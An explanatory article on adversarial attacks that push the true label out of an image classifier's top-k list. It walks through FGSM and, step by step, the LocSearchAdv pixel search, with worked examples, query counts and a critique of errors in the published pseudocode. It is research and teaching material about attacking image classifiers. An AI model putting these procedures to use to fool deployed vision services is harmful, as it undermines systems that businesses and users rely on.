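# Top-k misclassification: attacks that push the true label out of a classifier's ranked list

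## Ranked label lists and what counts as fooling one

Top-k misclassification occurs when the correct label of a picture is not among the k labels that an image classifier ranks highest. An attacker can cause it by altering the picture, usually so slightly that a person could still easily name the object. Computer scientists call the altered picture an adversarial example. Most research on adversarial examples deals with k = 1, where the attacker only has to displace the correct label from first place. Work on longer lists goes back to *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), in which Nina Narodytska and Shiva Kasiviswanathan described a search that changes a few pixels at a time until the correct label drops off the list.

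### From scores to a list

A neural network that classifies images computes one number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat each of these numbers as the probability that the image belongs to that class, and most of the field does the same. Sorting the labels by probability, from highest to lowest, gives the ranked list, and its first k entries are the top-k prediction. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so sorting by logits gives the same list. Equal scores make the order ambiguous, as *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning* (2020) points out, and in practice programs break such ties arbitrarily.

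The practice of accepting several guesses owes much to the yearly competition built on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2012 the competition used 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Labelling every object in every image would have been too expensive, so the organisers recorded one label for each image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple, where an algorithm cannot determine which fruit to name. The organisers therefore allowed up to five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. They also computed the error on the first guess alone, and a third measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012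 on the organisers kept only the five-guess rule. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) notes that the competition paper does not discuss the choice of five, and that the average number of objects per image is probably different.

Overlap between classes is another reason to allow k guesses. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015), in *Loss Functions for Top-k Error*, observed that label ambiguity grows with the number of classes, and asked whether error on the first guess was still the right measure. (They also found that ordinary softmax training does well for all k at once, so one network can serve lists of any length.) *Top-k Multiclass SVM* (2015) makes the same case. Some ImageNet classes are harder to tell apart than any two of its 120 dog breeds. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point to "laptop" and "notebook", and to "sunglass"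 and "sunglasses", which both contain pictures of sunglasses. They ran OpenCLIP, an open-source model that matches pictures with text, on the training images. It classified 35.8% of the "laptop" images as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". Of the images labelled "tiger cat", it classified 57.2% as "tabby", 23.8% as "tiger" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat". The evaluation in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) accepts either label for pairs of classes that nobody can separate by eye.

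Because of these overlaps, an attacker can fool the classifier by the usual count and do almost no harm, for example by changing "laptop" to "notebook". Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, note that ordinary attacks sometimes only swap the two highest-ranked classes, leaving the correct label in second place. To push the correct label out of the top five, an attack has to do more than swap it with a similar class.

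*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) warns that the five-guess rule may overstate how good a model is, because a match with one object in the picture can hide a mistake about another. Similarly, if a picture labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, an attack can push "strawberry" off the list and leave "apple", which is still correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that 33.3% deserve more than one label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. If the original label is wrong, an attack that pushes it off the list may remove an error. Published success rates on ImageNet use the original labels unless a paper says otherwise, so these labelling problems affect them to some degree.

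Outside competitions, users see ranked lists directly. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) cite recommender systems, web search and the image-labelling services Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) add Amazon Rekognition and the equivalent Microsoft and IBM products. Top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues.

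### k-misclassification and the rank margin

A classifier k-misclassifies an image if the true label is absent from its top-k prediction, meaning that at least k other labels rank above it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate top-k predictions with a four-label network that returns the probabilities (0.25, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45). Label 4 ranks first, followed by labels 1, 3 and 2. If the true label is 3, the network 2-misclassifies the image but does not 3-misclassify it.

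| k | Top-k prediction | Is the image k-misclassified? | Rank margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4} | yes | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 |
| 2 | {4, 1} | yes | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| 3 | {4, 1, 3} | no | 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 |

An attack that succeeds at some k also succeeds at every smaller k, because the longer list contains the shorter one. For example, a label missing from the top five is also missing from the top three. Success at one k does not guarantee success at a larger k, as the table shows with an attack that succeeds at k = 2 but fails at k = 3. When k equals the total number of labels, no attack can succeed because the list contains every label.

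The last column gives the rank margin, which is the true label's score minus the k-th highest score among all the other labels. It is negative exactly when k-misclassification occurs, and zero means a tie. With the notation that Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, use for ranked values, where s[k] is the k-th largest member of a set, the definition reads

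margin = s(true) − s[k], with s[k] taken over the wrong labels only.

Reza and colleagues define the margin with the opposite sign, so positive values mean the attack succeeds. Some papers compute the margin from probabilities and others from logits, which changes its size but not its sign. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25 therefore give the same logit margin as 0.002 and 0.0025, about −0.22, although the probability margins differ by a factor of 100.

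In targeted misclassification, the attacker instead picks one wrong label in advance and tries to rank it first. At k = 1, a successful targeted attack also misclassifies the image. For k > 1, achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. In the four-label output, if the true label is 3 and the target is 2, the image is 2-misclassified, but the target comes last. If the true label is 1 and the target is 4, the target comes first, but the true label is second, so it remains in the top-2 list. Attackers can also try to choose several labels in the list, or all of them in order, but this requires other methods.

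### How low the true label's probability must fall

Let p be the probability of the true label. If that label is outside the top k, then at least k other labels have probability p or more. Together with the true label they account for at least (k + 1)p. Probabilities add up to one, so (k + 1)p ≤ 1, and therefore

p ≤ 1/(k + 1).

When the true label is outside the top k, its probability can be at most 1/(k + 1), because at least k other labels must have probabilities as high or higher. This limit is 50% for k = 1, 20% for k = 4 and about 16.7% for k = 5. A true label with a probability of 30% can therefore rank second or third, but not sixth.

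Getting below the ceiling is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that, among ten labels, one wrong label has probability 0.9, the true label has 0.1 and the rest have almost none. The value 0.1 satisfies the bound for every k up to 9, yet the true label is second, so the attack has succeeded only for k = 1. Lowering p further does not help if the same wrong label gains whatever the true label loses. At 0.999 against 0.001, the true label is still second. For k ≥ 2, no threshold on p alone guarantees success. At least k wrong labels must end up above the true one, and an attack that only lowers p, such as the local search of 2016, does not control whether this happens.

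### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as a label's score, would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for attacks made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and explains that such attacks mainly serve to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner argue that assuming white-box access is also realistic, since an attacker can often train a substitute model, attack it, and use the altered image against the real target.

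A black-box attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. NIST calls an attack score-based if the outputs include confidence scores and decision-based if they contain only the final label. This distinction matters more for lists than for single labels, because an attacker who sees only the first label can tell whether a 1-misclassification has occurred but not whether the true label is now second or twentieth. Score-based attacks also differ in which scores they need. Reza and colleagues assume that every query returns the probabilities of all classes, whereas Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan need only the probability of the true label and the top-k list. Since services may charge for queries or monitor them, the number of queries is the natural measure of a black-box attack's efficiency.

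### How large a change is

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another one, so every result needs a measure of how much the image has changed. Write the image as a row of pixel values and let v be the row of differences between the altered and the original values. The general formula, which Carlini and Wagner give, is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p is now the order of the norm and has nothing to do with probability. With p = 1 it gives L1, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it gives L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without bound it approaches L-infinity, the largest single change. L0 is by convention the number of entries that changed at all.

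A greyscale image has four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9), and another changes them to (0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8).

| Differences | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The upper row is a small example of a sparse attack, which changes few pixels, each possibly by a lot, and is best measured in L0. The lower row is an example of a dense attack, which changes all or most pixels by a little and is small in L2 or L-infinity. Which change is smaller depends on which column's norm is used, so a claim that one attack "needs less perturbation" than another means little unless the norm is known. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such measure perfectly captures what people perceive as similar.

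The reported size of a change depends on how it is measured and on the scale of the pixel values. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and Carlini and Wagner count it once in L0 if any of the three changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the mean absolute change, which is L1 divided by the number of pixel values (0.175 and 0.1 for the two rows above). A step of 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many networks take images that preprocessing has shifted and rescaled to another range.

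### The fast gradient sign method

The dense attack that most early papers use for comparison is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a white-box attack that consists of one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the true label and θ the network's parameters. J is the loss, which training minimizes; it is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is 0, and ε is the step size. If a four-pixel image has the gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1, −3) and ε is 0.1, the change is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which is the dense row of the table above.

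The sign comes from a linear approximation, in which a small change to the image raises the loss by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest rise comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The predicted rise is then ε times the L1 size of the gradient, or 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.56 in the example. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so tiny contributions can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a well-known ImageNet network, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

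Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Its formula also omits k, which limits its use against ranked lists. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, the step pushes that probability down regardless of how many wrong labels end up above it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote that they knew of no straightforward extension of FGSM to k > 1.

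### Error after attack and fooling rate

Papers report success in at least two ways that are easy to confuse. One is error after attack, the share of the whole test set that the classifier gets wrong once the attacker has processed every image, including images that were misclassified from the start. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report this figure, although they call an attack on a single image successful only if the classifier ranked the true label first before the attack.

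The top-k fooling rate is the share of images whose original label is missing from the top-k prediction after the attack. Tursynbek and colleagues define the original label as the one the network ranked first before the attack, whether or not it was correct. Other papers use the true label and test only images the network had classified correctly.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack with k = 1 makes it misclassify 600 of those but leaves its predictions on the other 200 images unchanged. The error after attack is 80%, and the attack succeeded on 75% of the images that were originally classified correctly. The fooling rate by the formula of Tursynbek and colleagues is 60%, because the predicted label changed on 600 of the 1,000 images. If the attack had also changed the predicted label on the 200 images that were already misclassified, the fooling rate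 would be 80%, even if some of those changes corrected the mistake. An attack that does nothing has a fooling rate of zero and an error after attack of 20%. This gap narrows as k grows, because a classifier with more guesses gets fewer images wrong before the attack.

Whichever measure a paper uses, its result at k = 1 is a poor guide to its results at larger k. Tursynbek and colleagues chose the FGSM step size ε to give a fooling rate of about 90% at k = 1, then measured the rate for the same attack at larger k. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the fooling rate fell from 90.1% at k = 1 to 43.0% at k = 2 and 6.2% at k = 5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it fell less steeply, from 89.2% at k = 1 to 43.7% at k = 5. A different ε could give different rates.

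## Greedy local search over pixels, step by step

FGSM changes every pixel at once. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan first asked whether changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify an image. It often could, but the pixel sometimes needed a value outside the valid image range. They designed their local search to avoid such values.

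### One random pixel

They called a pixel critical if some change to that pixel alone makes the network misclassify the image. To test a pixel, they replaced each of its colour values v with

p × sign(v),

where p is a strength that the attacker chooses. They worked with normalised images, in which preprocessing has shifted the pixel values so that they lie on both sides of zero, between a lower bound LB and an upper bound UB. A positive value becomes p and a negative value becomes −p. The experiments count a pixel as critical only if this particular change works, so they may miss pixels that some other change would make critical.

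The procedure, RandAdv, picks a pixel at random, changes it, checks whether the network's first label is now wrong, and starts again from the original image. The number of trials was half the number of pixels, or 512 for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. If 1% of the pixels in such an image are critical, 512 random trials find at least one more than 99% of the time. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran the procedure on 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets, with p set to 1, 5, 10 and 100, and averaged the results over the images the network had classified correctly.

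Critical pixels were common, and they became more common as p grew. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical. Even p = 1 was sometimes enough. Changing one pixel made the classifier label an automobile as a truck, and changing one pixel in another image made it label a cat as a dog. The procedure found fewer critical pixels on MNIST, where most of the image is background, and on STL10, where the photographs are 96 × 96 pixels and each pixel probably matters less.

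For ImageNet, they changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image, and allowed 5,000 trials per image with larger values of p. Again, a larger p made it easier to find a set that fooled the network.

The weakness of this experiment is the size of p. If valid values run from −0.5 to 0.5, a pixel set to 100 is 200 times the largest valid value. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so one value that large can outweigh all the values around it. The 80% figure therefore measures how networks react to inputs that are not images, and it reveals little about how many pixels are critical within the valid range. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged the problem and responded by choosing the pixels carefully, so that smaller changes would be enough.

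### The search

Local search is a general method for optimisation problems such as scheduling. It starts from a candidate solution, evaluates a few nearby candidates, uses the results to choose the next one, and repeats. It can stop without finding a solution even when one exists, so a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe.

The LocSearchAdv attack tries to minimise the probability that the network gives to the true label. The steps below use the settings from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's experiments.

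1. Pick 10% of the pixel positions at random.
2. For each of these positions, make a probe: a copy of the current image in which that one pixel has the value p × sign(v) in every colour channel.
3. Submit each probe to the network and read the true label's probability.
4. Select the t = 5 pixels whose probes gave the lowest probabilities.
5. In the current image, multiply the values of these five pixels by r = 3/2, and wrap any result that leaves the valid range around to the other end.
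6. Submit the new image. If the true label is no longer in the top k, stop and report success.
7. Otherwise, draw a square around each of the five changed pixels, reaching d = 5 pixels in every direction, and go back to step 2 with the positions inside the squares. Give up after R = 150 rounds.

The attacker discards the probes, but the changes from step 5 accumulate across rounds. With five pixels a round and 150 rounds, the search can change at most 750 pixels. That is 73% of a CIFAR-10 image but 1.5% of a 224 × 224 image.

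The list length k appears only in step 6. With the same random start, a run at k = 4 makes the same changes as a run at k = 1, then continues if the true label is still among the first four. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell as k rose.

**Wrapping.** If r × v is above UB, the attacker subtracts the width of the valid range, UB − LB. If it is below LB, the attacker adds that width. Because r is at most 2, one such correction always brings the value back into range. With a range from −0.5 to 0.5 and r = 3/2, the effect depends heavily on the original value:

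- A value between −1/3 and 1/3 moves away from zero by half its own size, so 0.2 becomes 0.3.
- A value beyond those limits jumps to the other side of zero. For example, 0.4 becomes 0.6, which is too large, and wraps to −0.4.
- A value of exactly zero never changes.

Each jump covers at least three quarters of the whole range. In the 2017 version of the paper, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote that wrapping keeps pixel values closer "in absolute sense" to the originals than simple rounding. If simple rounding means cutting the value off at the limit, 0.4 would become 0.5, a change of 0.1, whereas wrapping turns it into −0.4, a change of 0.8. The claim could hold only if the sign is ignored, since 0.4 and −0.4 have the same magnitude. Even then it fails for some values. For example, 0.48 wraps to −0.28, and 0.28 is further from 0.48 than 0.5 is.

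After each round, the attacker adjusts p based on the true label's average probability over the probes of the selected pixels. If the average is close to one, they raise p; if it is low, for example below 0.3, they reduce p. Raising p helps because when a network is almost certain of the true label, weak probes all return nearly the same probability, and the ranking depends on tiny differences. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give neither a starting value nor a step size for p, and in 2017 they added that the adjustment is not critical.

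They place no limit on p, so the probes may not be valid images, although the final image always is. An attacker who runs the network on their own computer can submit such probes, but an online service that accepts ordinary image files cannot receive them. Submitting them therefore requires more access than reading scores from a service usually provides, which matters because the attack's main attraction is how little it needs.

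After changing a pixel, the attacker excludes it for the next 30 rounds, because the search could otherwise keep returning to the most sensitive pixels. A pixel changed in round 1 becomes available again in round 32, so the search can change the same pixel at most five times in 150 rounds.

### One round on a small image

This invented example uses a greyscale image of 4 × 4 pixels with valid values from −0.5 to 0.5. A network with four labels gives the true label a probability of 0.60. The attacker wants to push that label out of the top two, so k = 2. To keep the example small, p = 1, t = 2 and d = 1, and the search starts from four random pixels instead of 10% of the image.

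| Pixel (row, column) | Value | Value in the probe | True label's probability | Drop from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | −0.3 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| (2, 2) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| (3, 3) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| (4, 1) | −0.2 | −1 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

The probes at (2, 2) and (1, 4) did the most damage, so the attacker changes these two pixels. At (2, 2), 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 is out of range and wraps to −0.4. At (1, 4), 1.5 × (−0.3) = −0.45 is in range and needs no wrapping.

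Suppose the network gives the new image a probability of 0.35 for the true label and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 for the other three. The true label is now second. An attack with k = 1 would stop here, but this one has to continue because the rank margin at k = 2 is 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.15.

For round two, the attacker draws a 3 × 3 square around each changed pixel. The square around (2, 2) contains nine positions. The one around (1, 4) extends past the corner of the image and contains only four, two of which are also in the first square. Together the squares cover 11 positions, and the attacker excludes the two pixels they have just changed, which leaves nine. Round one used five queries, four for the probes and one for the new image.

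### In what sense the probes approximate a gradient

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe the probes as an "implicit approximation" to the gradient. Let f be the true label's probability as a function of one pixel value v, with the rest of the image fixed. The slope of f can be estimated from two evaluations:

slope ≈ [f(v + h) − f(v)] / h.

This finite difference approaches the corresponding gradient entry as h shrinks to zero. In LocSearchAdv, the step is h = p × sign(v) − v. For pixel (2, 2) in the example, h is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and f changes by −0.29, so the estimated slope is about −0.48.

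The attacker ranks the pixels by the probability each probe returns and never computes this ratio. Because f(v) is the same for every probe in a round, this gives the same order as ranking them by how far the probability dropped. The order may differ from that of the slopes because step length varies from pixel to pixel. In a colour image, each probe also changes three values at once, and the attacker cannot separate their effects.

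Estimating the whole gradient would take far more queries, at least one for every pixel value, which means 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image. LocSearchAdv limits the number of queries by probing only a small part of the image in each round. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, later estimated gradients explicitly from class probabilities and proposed ways to stop the number of queries from growing with the size of the input.

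The main reason for caution about the comparison is that h is large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes this precise for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount within the valid range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) considers the rank margin at k = 1, computed from logits and written m, and proves that

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2.

Here v is the change to one pixel, Δm is the true change in the margin, and g · v is the change that the gradient predicts. C is the number of colour channels, and λ bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel changes. The error in the prediction is at most λ/2 times the squared length of v, which can be as large as C when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a colour pixel with three channels, the error can therefore reach 1.5λ. If each channel moved by only 0.01, this limit would be 10,000 times smaller,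 while the predicted change would be only 100 times smaller. The gradient is therefore reliable for small changes but can be unreliable when a pixel changes across its full range.

Measurements in the same paper confirm this. The experimenters stopped a sparse search before its thousandth step and compared the gradient's prediction for each further pixel with the true effect of changing it. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. It was −0.09 on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. These figures concern margins and a different search, so they do not measure LocSearchAdv's accuracy. They do make it doubtful that its strong probes recover the gradient closely.

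A large probe can still help an attacker, because it measures the actual effect of a large change, which is more useful than a prediction if the attacker then makes the same change. But LocSearchAdv makes a different change. The probe pushes a value away from zero (as long as p is larger than the value), whereas wrapping sends a strong value to the other side of zero. In the example, the probe raised pixel (2, 2) from 0.4 to 1, but the attack lowered it to −0.4. If f were a straight line, lowering the pixel would have raised the true label's probability. The method therefore relies on the assumption that a pixel sensitive to one large change is also sensitive to another, perhaps in the opposite direction.

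LocSearchAdv also keeps its changes without checking that they helped. It selects pixels greedily, but after step 5 the attacker only tests whether the true label has left the list, and does not undo the round if that label's probability has risen. It is unknown how much undoing such rounds would have helped in 2016. In the 2026 attack, accepting every proposed change instead of only those that improved the loss raised the share of images on which the attack failed by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

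### Overlap with saliency maps

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* also contains a direct comparison with gradients. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Here the score is the largest absolute derivative of the true label's probability with respect to any of the pixel's colour channels. Computing this score requires white-box access, which the researchers had but the attack did not use.

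On ImageNet, an average of more than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv changed were among the 10% with the highest saliency. Random selection would give about 10%. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan calculated that, with around 200 changed pixels per image, the overlap was 6.12 standard errors above chance. They concluded that the search finds some of the salient pixels without computing a gradient.

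The calculation treats the 200 pixels as independent draws, but from the second round on, the search only looks near pixels it has just changed. If the first few fall in a salient region, many of the later ones will too. This clustering makes the overlap vary more from image to image, so 6.12 overstates the certainty for any single image. Clustering alone would not move the average away from 10%, so an average of 23% is still good evidence that the probes find influential pixels. The overlap is modest, though, with up to 77% of the changed pixels outside the most salient tenth. Some of this gap is expected, because saliency describes the original image and the search moves on to altered ones.

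### Errors in the published description

Implementing LocSearchAdv exactly as published produces a different attack. Each probe's score is the true label's probability, which the attacker wants to lower, but both the 2016 and 2017 versions sort the probes by descending score and take the first t. In the example, this would select (4, 1) and (3, 3), the two pixels whose probes lowered that probability the least.

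The intention is clear from the surrounding text, which describes the pixels whose probes cause a larger decrease as the more useful ones. For targeted attacks, which try to raise the probability of a chosen wrong label, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say to sort in increasing order, which is also backwards. Both instructions would be correct if "score" meant the drop in probability instead of the probability itself. The mistake is probably in that definition, though the paper doesn't contain enough information to confirm this.

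Later programmers read the algorithm in the sensible way. In *Foolbox*, a package of attacks, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe it as changing the pixels to which the model is most sensitive. Royal Bank of Canada's *localsearch.py*, part of the AdverTorch toolbox, sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest.

The pseudocode has a second error at the end of round i, where it builds the next set of positions from the pixels changed in round i − 1. In the first round there are no such pixels, so the search could not continue. In the text's version, the set for round i + 1 is built from the pixels changed in round i. The pseudocode also leaves out the 30-round exclusion and the rule for adjusting p, which appear only in the description of the experiments.

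The available programs differ from the paper in other ways, so anyone who compares a new attack with "local search" needs to know which program produced the figures. Foolbox's documentation page *Score-based attacks* lists the paper's values for r, d, t and R as defaults, with p = 10. Foolbox also offers top-k misclassification as a success criterion.

The Royal Bank of Canada program accepts a value for k but never uses it, and checks only the top label. Unless the user asks for compatibility with Foolbox, it starts each round from the original image, so changes do not accumulate and the result never differs from the original in more than five pixels. It stops after ten rounds by default. It does clip every probe to the valid range before scoring it, so it does not need to submit images with invalid pixel values. A low success rate from this program would be weak evidence of how well the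 2016 attack works.

### Counting the queries

Each probe takes one query, as does the test at the end of each round. The first round probes 10% of the pixels, which is about 102 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image or about 5,018 of the 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image.

In later rounds, the number of probes depends on the squares. Under the formula in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, each square runs from d = 5 positions before the changed pixel to 5 positions after it. Including the pixel itself, the side is 2d + 1 = 11, so five squares contain up to 5 × 121 = 605 positions. Fewer remain when the squares overlap or extend past the edge of the image, and the exclusion rule can remove a few more. The paper gives the side as 2d = 10, which would make at most 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 probes.

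The results tables give the time per image and the share of changed pixels but no query counts. We can estimate the counts because each round changes five pixels. The table below uses the averages for successful attacks at k = 1 on one CIFAR-10 network (Network-in-Network without batch normalisation) and one ImageNet network (VGG CNN-S). It assumes no pixel changed twice and the squares never overlapped, so the true totals are probably lower.

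| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of pixels changed | 3.24% | 0.43% |
| Average number of pixels changed | 33 | 216 |
| Average number of rounds | 6.6 | 43 |
| Probes in round one | 102 | 5,018 |
| Probes in each later round, at most | 605 | 605 |
| Total queries, at most about | 3,500 | 30,600 |

Failed attacks use more queries because they run for all 150 rounds, up to about 90,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 95,000 for an ImageNet image.

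These figures conflict with the 2017 version, where Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of network evaluations, or "oracle queries". On CIFAR-10, the first round alone uses about three queries for every pixel the whole attack changes, and on ImageNet about 23. Overlapping squares don't resolve the conflict, because they reduce the number of queries only from the second round on.

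It would be correct if one "evaluation" meant one batch. A graphics processor can evaluate many images together, and the Royal Bank of Canada program submits all the probes of a round at once. Each round, which changes five pixels, would then need two evaluations, one for the probes and one for the new image. But an online service would count each probe as a separate evaluation.

By that count, local search takes a lot of computation. *BreakingBED* (2021), a study of attacks on compressed networks, describes it as simple to implement but computationally intensive, and rates GenAttack, a black-box attack based on a genetic algorithm, as faster. The Royal Bank of Canada program limits the computation by scoring at most 128 randomly chosen positions per round. On a 224 × 224 image, that reduces the first round from 10% of the pixels to about 0.26%, so the search is much more likely to miss the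 pixels that matter most.

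## What happened on CIFAR-10 as k rose from one to four

In LocSearchAdv, the list length k only determines when the attacker stops. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried values of k above 1 in only one experiment. They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images on Network-in-Network, a convolutional design from 2014, without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers).

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
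|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k error before the attack | 16.54% | 6.88% | 3.58% | 1.84% |
| Top-k error after the attack | 97.89% | 80.81% | 70.23% | 60.00% |
| Success on images not already k-misclassified | 97.5% | 79.4% | 69.1% | 59.3% |
| Pixels changed | 3.24% | 6.27% | 6.78% | 7.27% |
| Mean absolute change per pixel value | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time per image | 0.58 s | 1.51 s | 1.72 s | 1.92 s |
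| Confidence | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last four rows are averages over successful attacks. The success rates in the third row follow from the two error rates above them, if we assume that images the network k-misclassified before the attack stay k-misclassified. Under this assumption, at k = 4, 98.16% of test images had the true label on the list before the attack, and the attack removed it for 60.00 − 1.84 = 58.16% of all test images, so the success rate is 58.16/98.16 = 59.3%. The assumption is reasonable because the attacker stops after the first round that leaves the true label off the list. It also matters little at k = 4, since the success rate would be 61.1% even if the attack had put the true label back on the list for every image that started without it.

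Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concluded that their images fool even a system with four guesses, which is true of about three images in five. The error falls most between k = 1 and k = 2, by 17 percentage points. On roughly that share of the images, the search could move the true label out of first place but not out of the top two.

The errors at k = 2, 3 and 4 are almost exactly the 80%, 70% and 60% that a random ordering of ten labels would give, but this doesn't mean that the search scrambles the ranking. The attacker checks the list after each of the 150 rounds and needs the true label to be missing only once. If every round put the labels in a fresh random order, the true label would leave the top four at least once on practically every image, but on 40% of the images it was still there at every check.

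More rounds would probably have helped few of the failed attacks at k = 4, which had already run for 150 rounds, ten times as long as the average success. The average successful attack at k = 4 changed 74 pixels, which takes about 15 rounds and at most about 8,500 queries, compared with 7 rounds and 3,500 queries at k = 1. These averages leave out the failures, so they understate how much harder the task becomes as k grows.

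### Where the lost probability goes

The search only lowers the true label's probability p, and one wrong label can take nearly everything that the true label loses.

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) analysed this for white-box attacks that raise the usual loss, −log p, and so lower p, the true label's probability. They calculated that an attack following the loss's gradient with respect to the logits pushes the true label's logit down in proportion to 1 − p and each wrong label's logit up in proportion to that label's own probability. In their example, the network gives the true label A a probability of 0.64, B 0.29 and C 0.07, so the push is −0.36 on A, +0.29 on B and +0.07 on C.

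The attack therefore helps B about four times as much as C, and B's share grows as it pulls ahead. This is efficient for k = 1, since B is the label most likely to overtake A, but when k = 2, C must also overtake A, and the attack helps C very little. LocSearchAdv changes pixels by large amounts and cannot adjust logits directly, so the calculation describes only a tendency in its results.

The confidence figures fit this explanation. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan do not define confidence precisely, but it is presumably the probability of the top-ranked label. It rises from 0.72 at k = 1 to 0.89 at k = 2, as one would expect if the search kept raising the probability of a wrong label that already ranked first.

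A dominant wrong label makes the remaining task much harder. If it holds 0.90, all the other labels share 0.10. For the true label to be fifth, three more wrong labels must each have at least as much probability as it has, so 4p ≤ 0.10 and p ≤ 0.025. In general, if the leading wrong label has probability c, the true label can be outside the top k only if

p ≤ (1 − c)/k.

With the average confidences in the table, this limit is 0.28 for k = 1, 0.055 for k = 2, 0.033 for k = 3 and 0.025 for k = 4. The general ceiling of 1/(k + 1) is 0.20 at k = 4, eight times as high.

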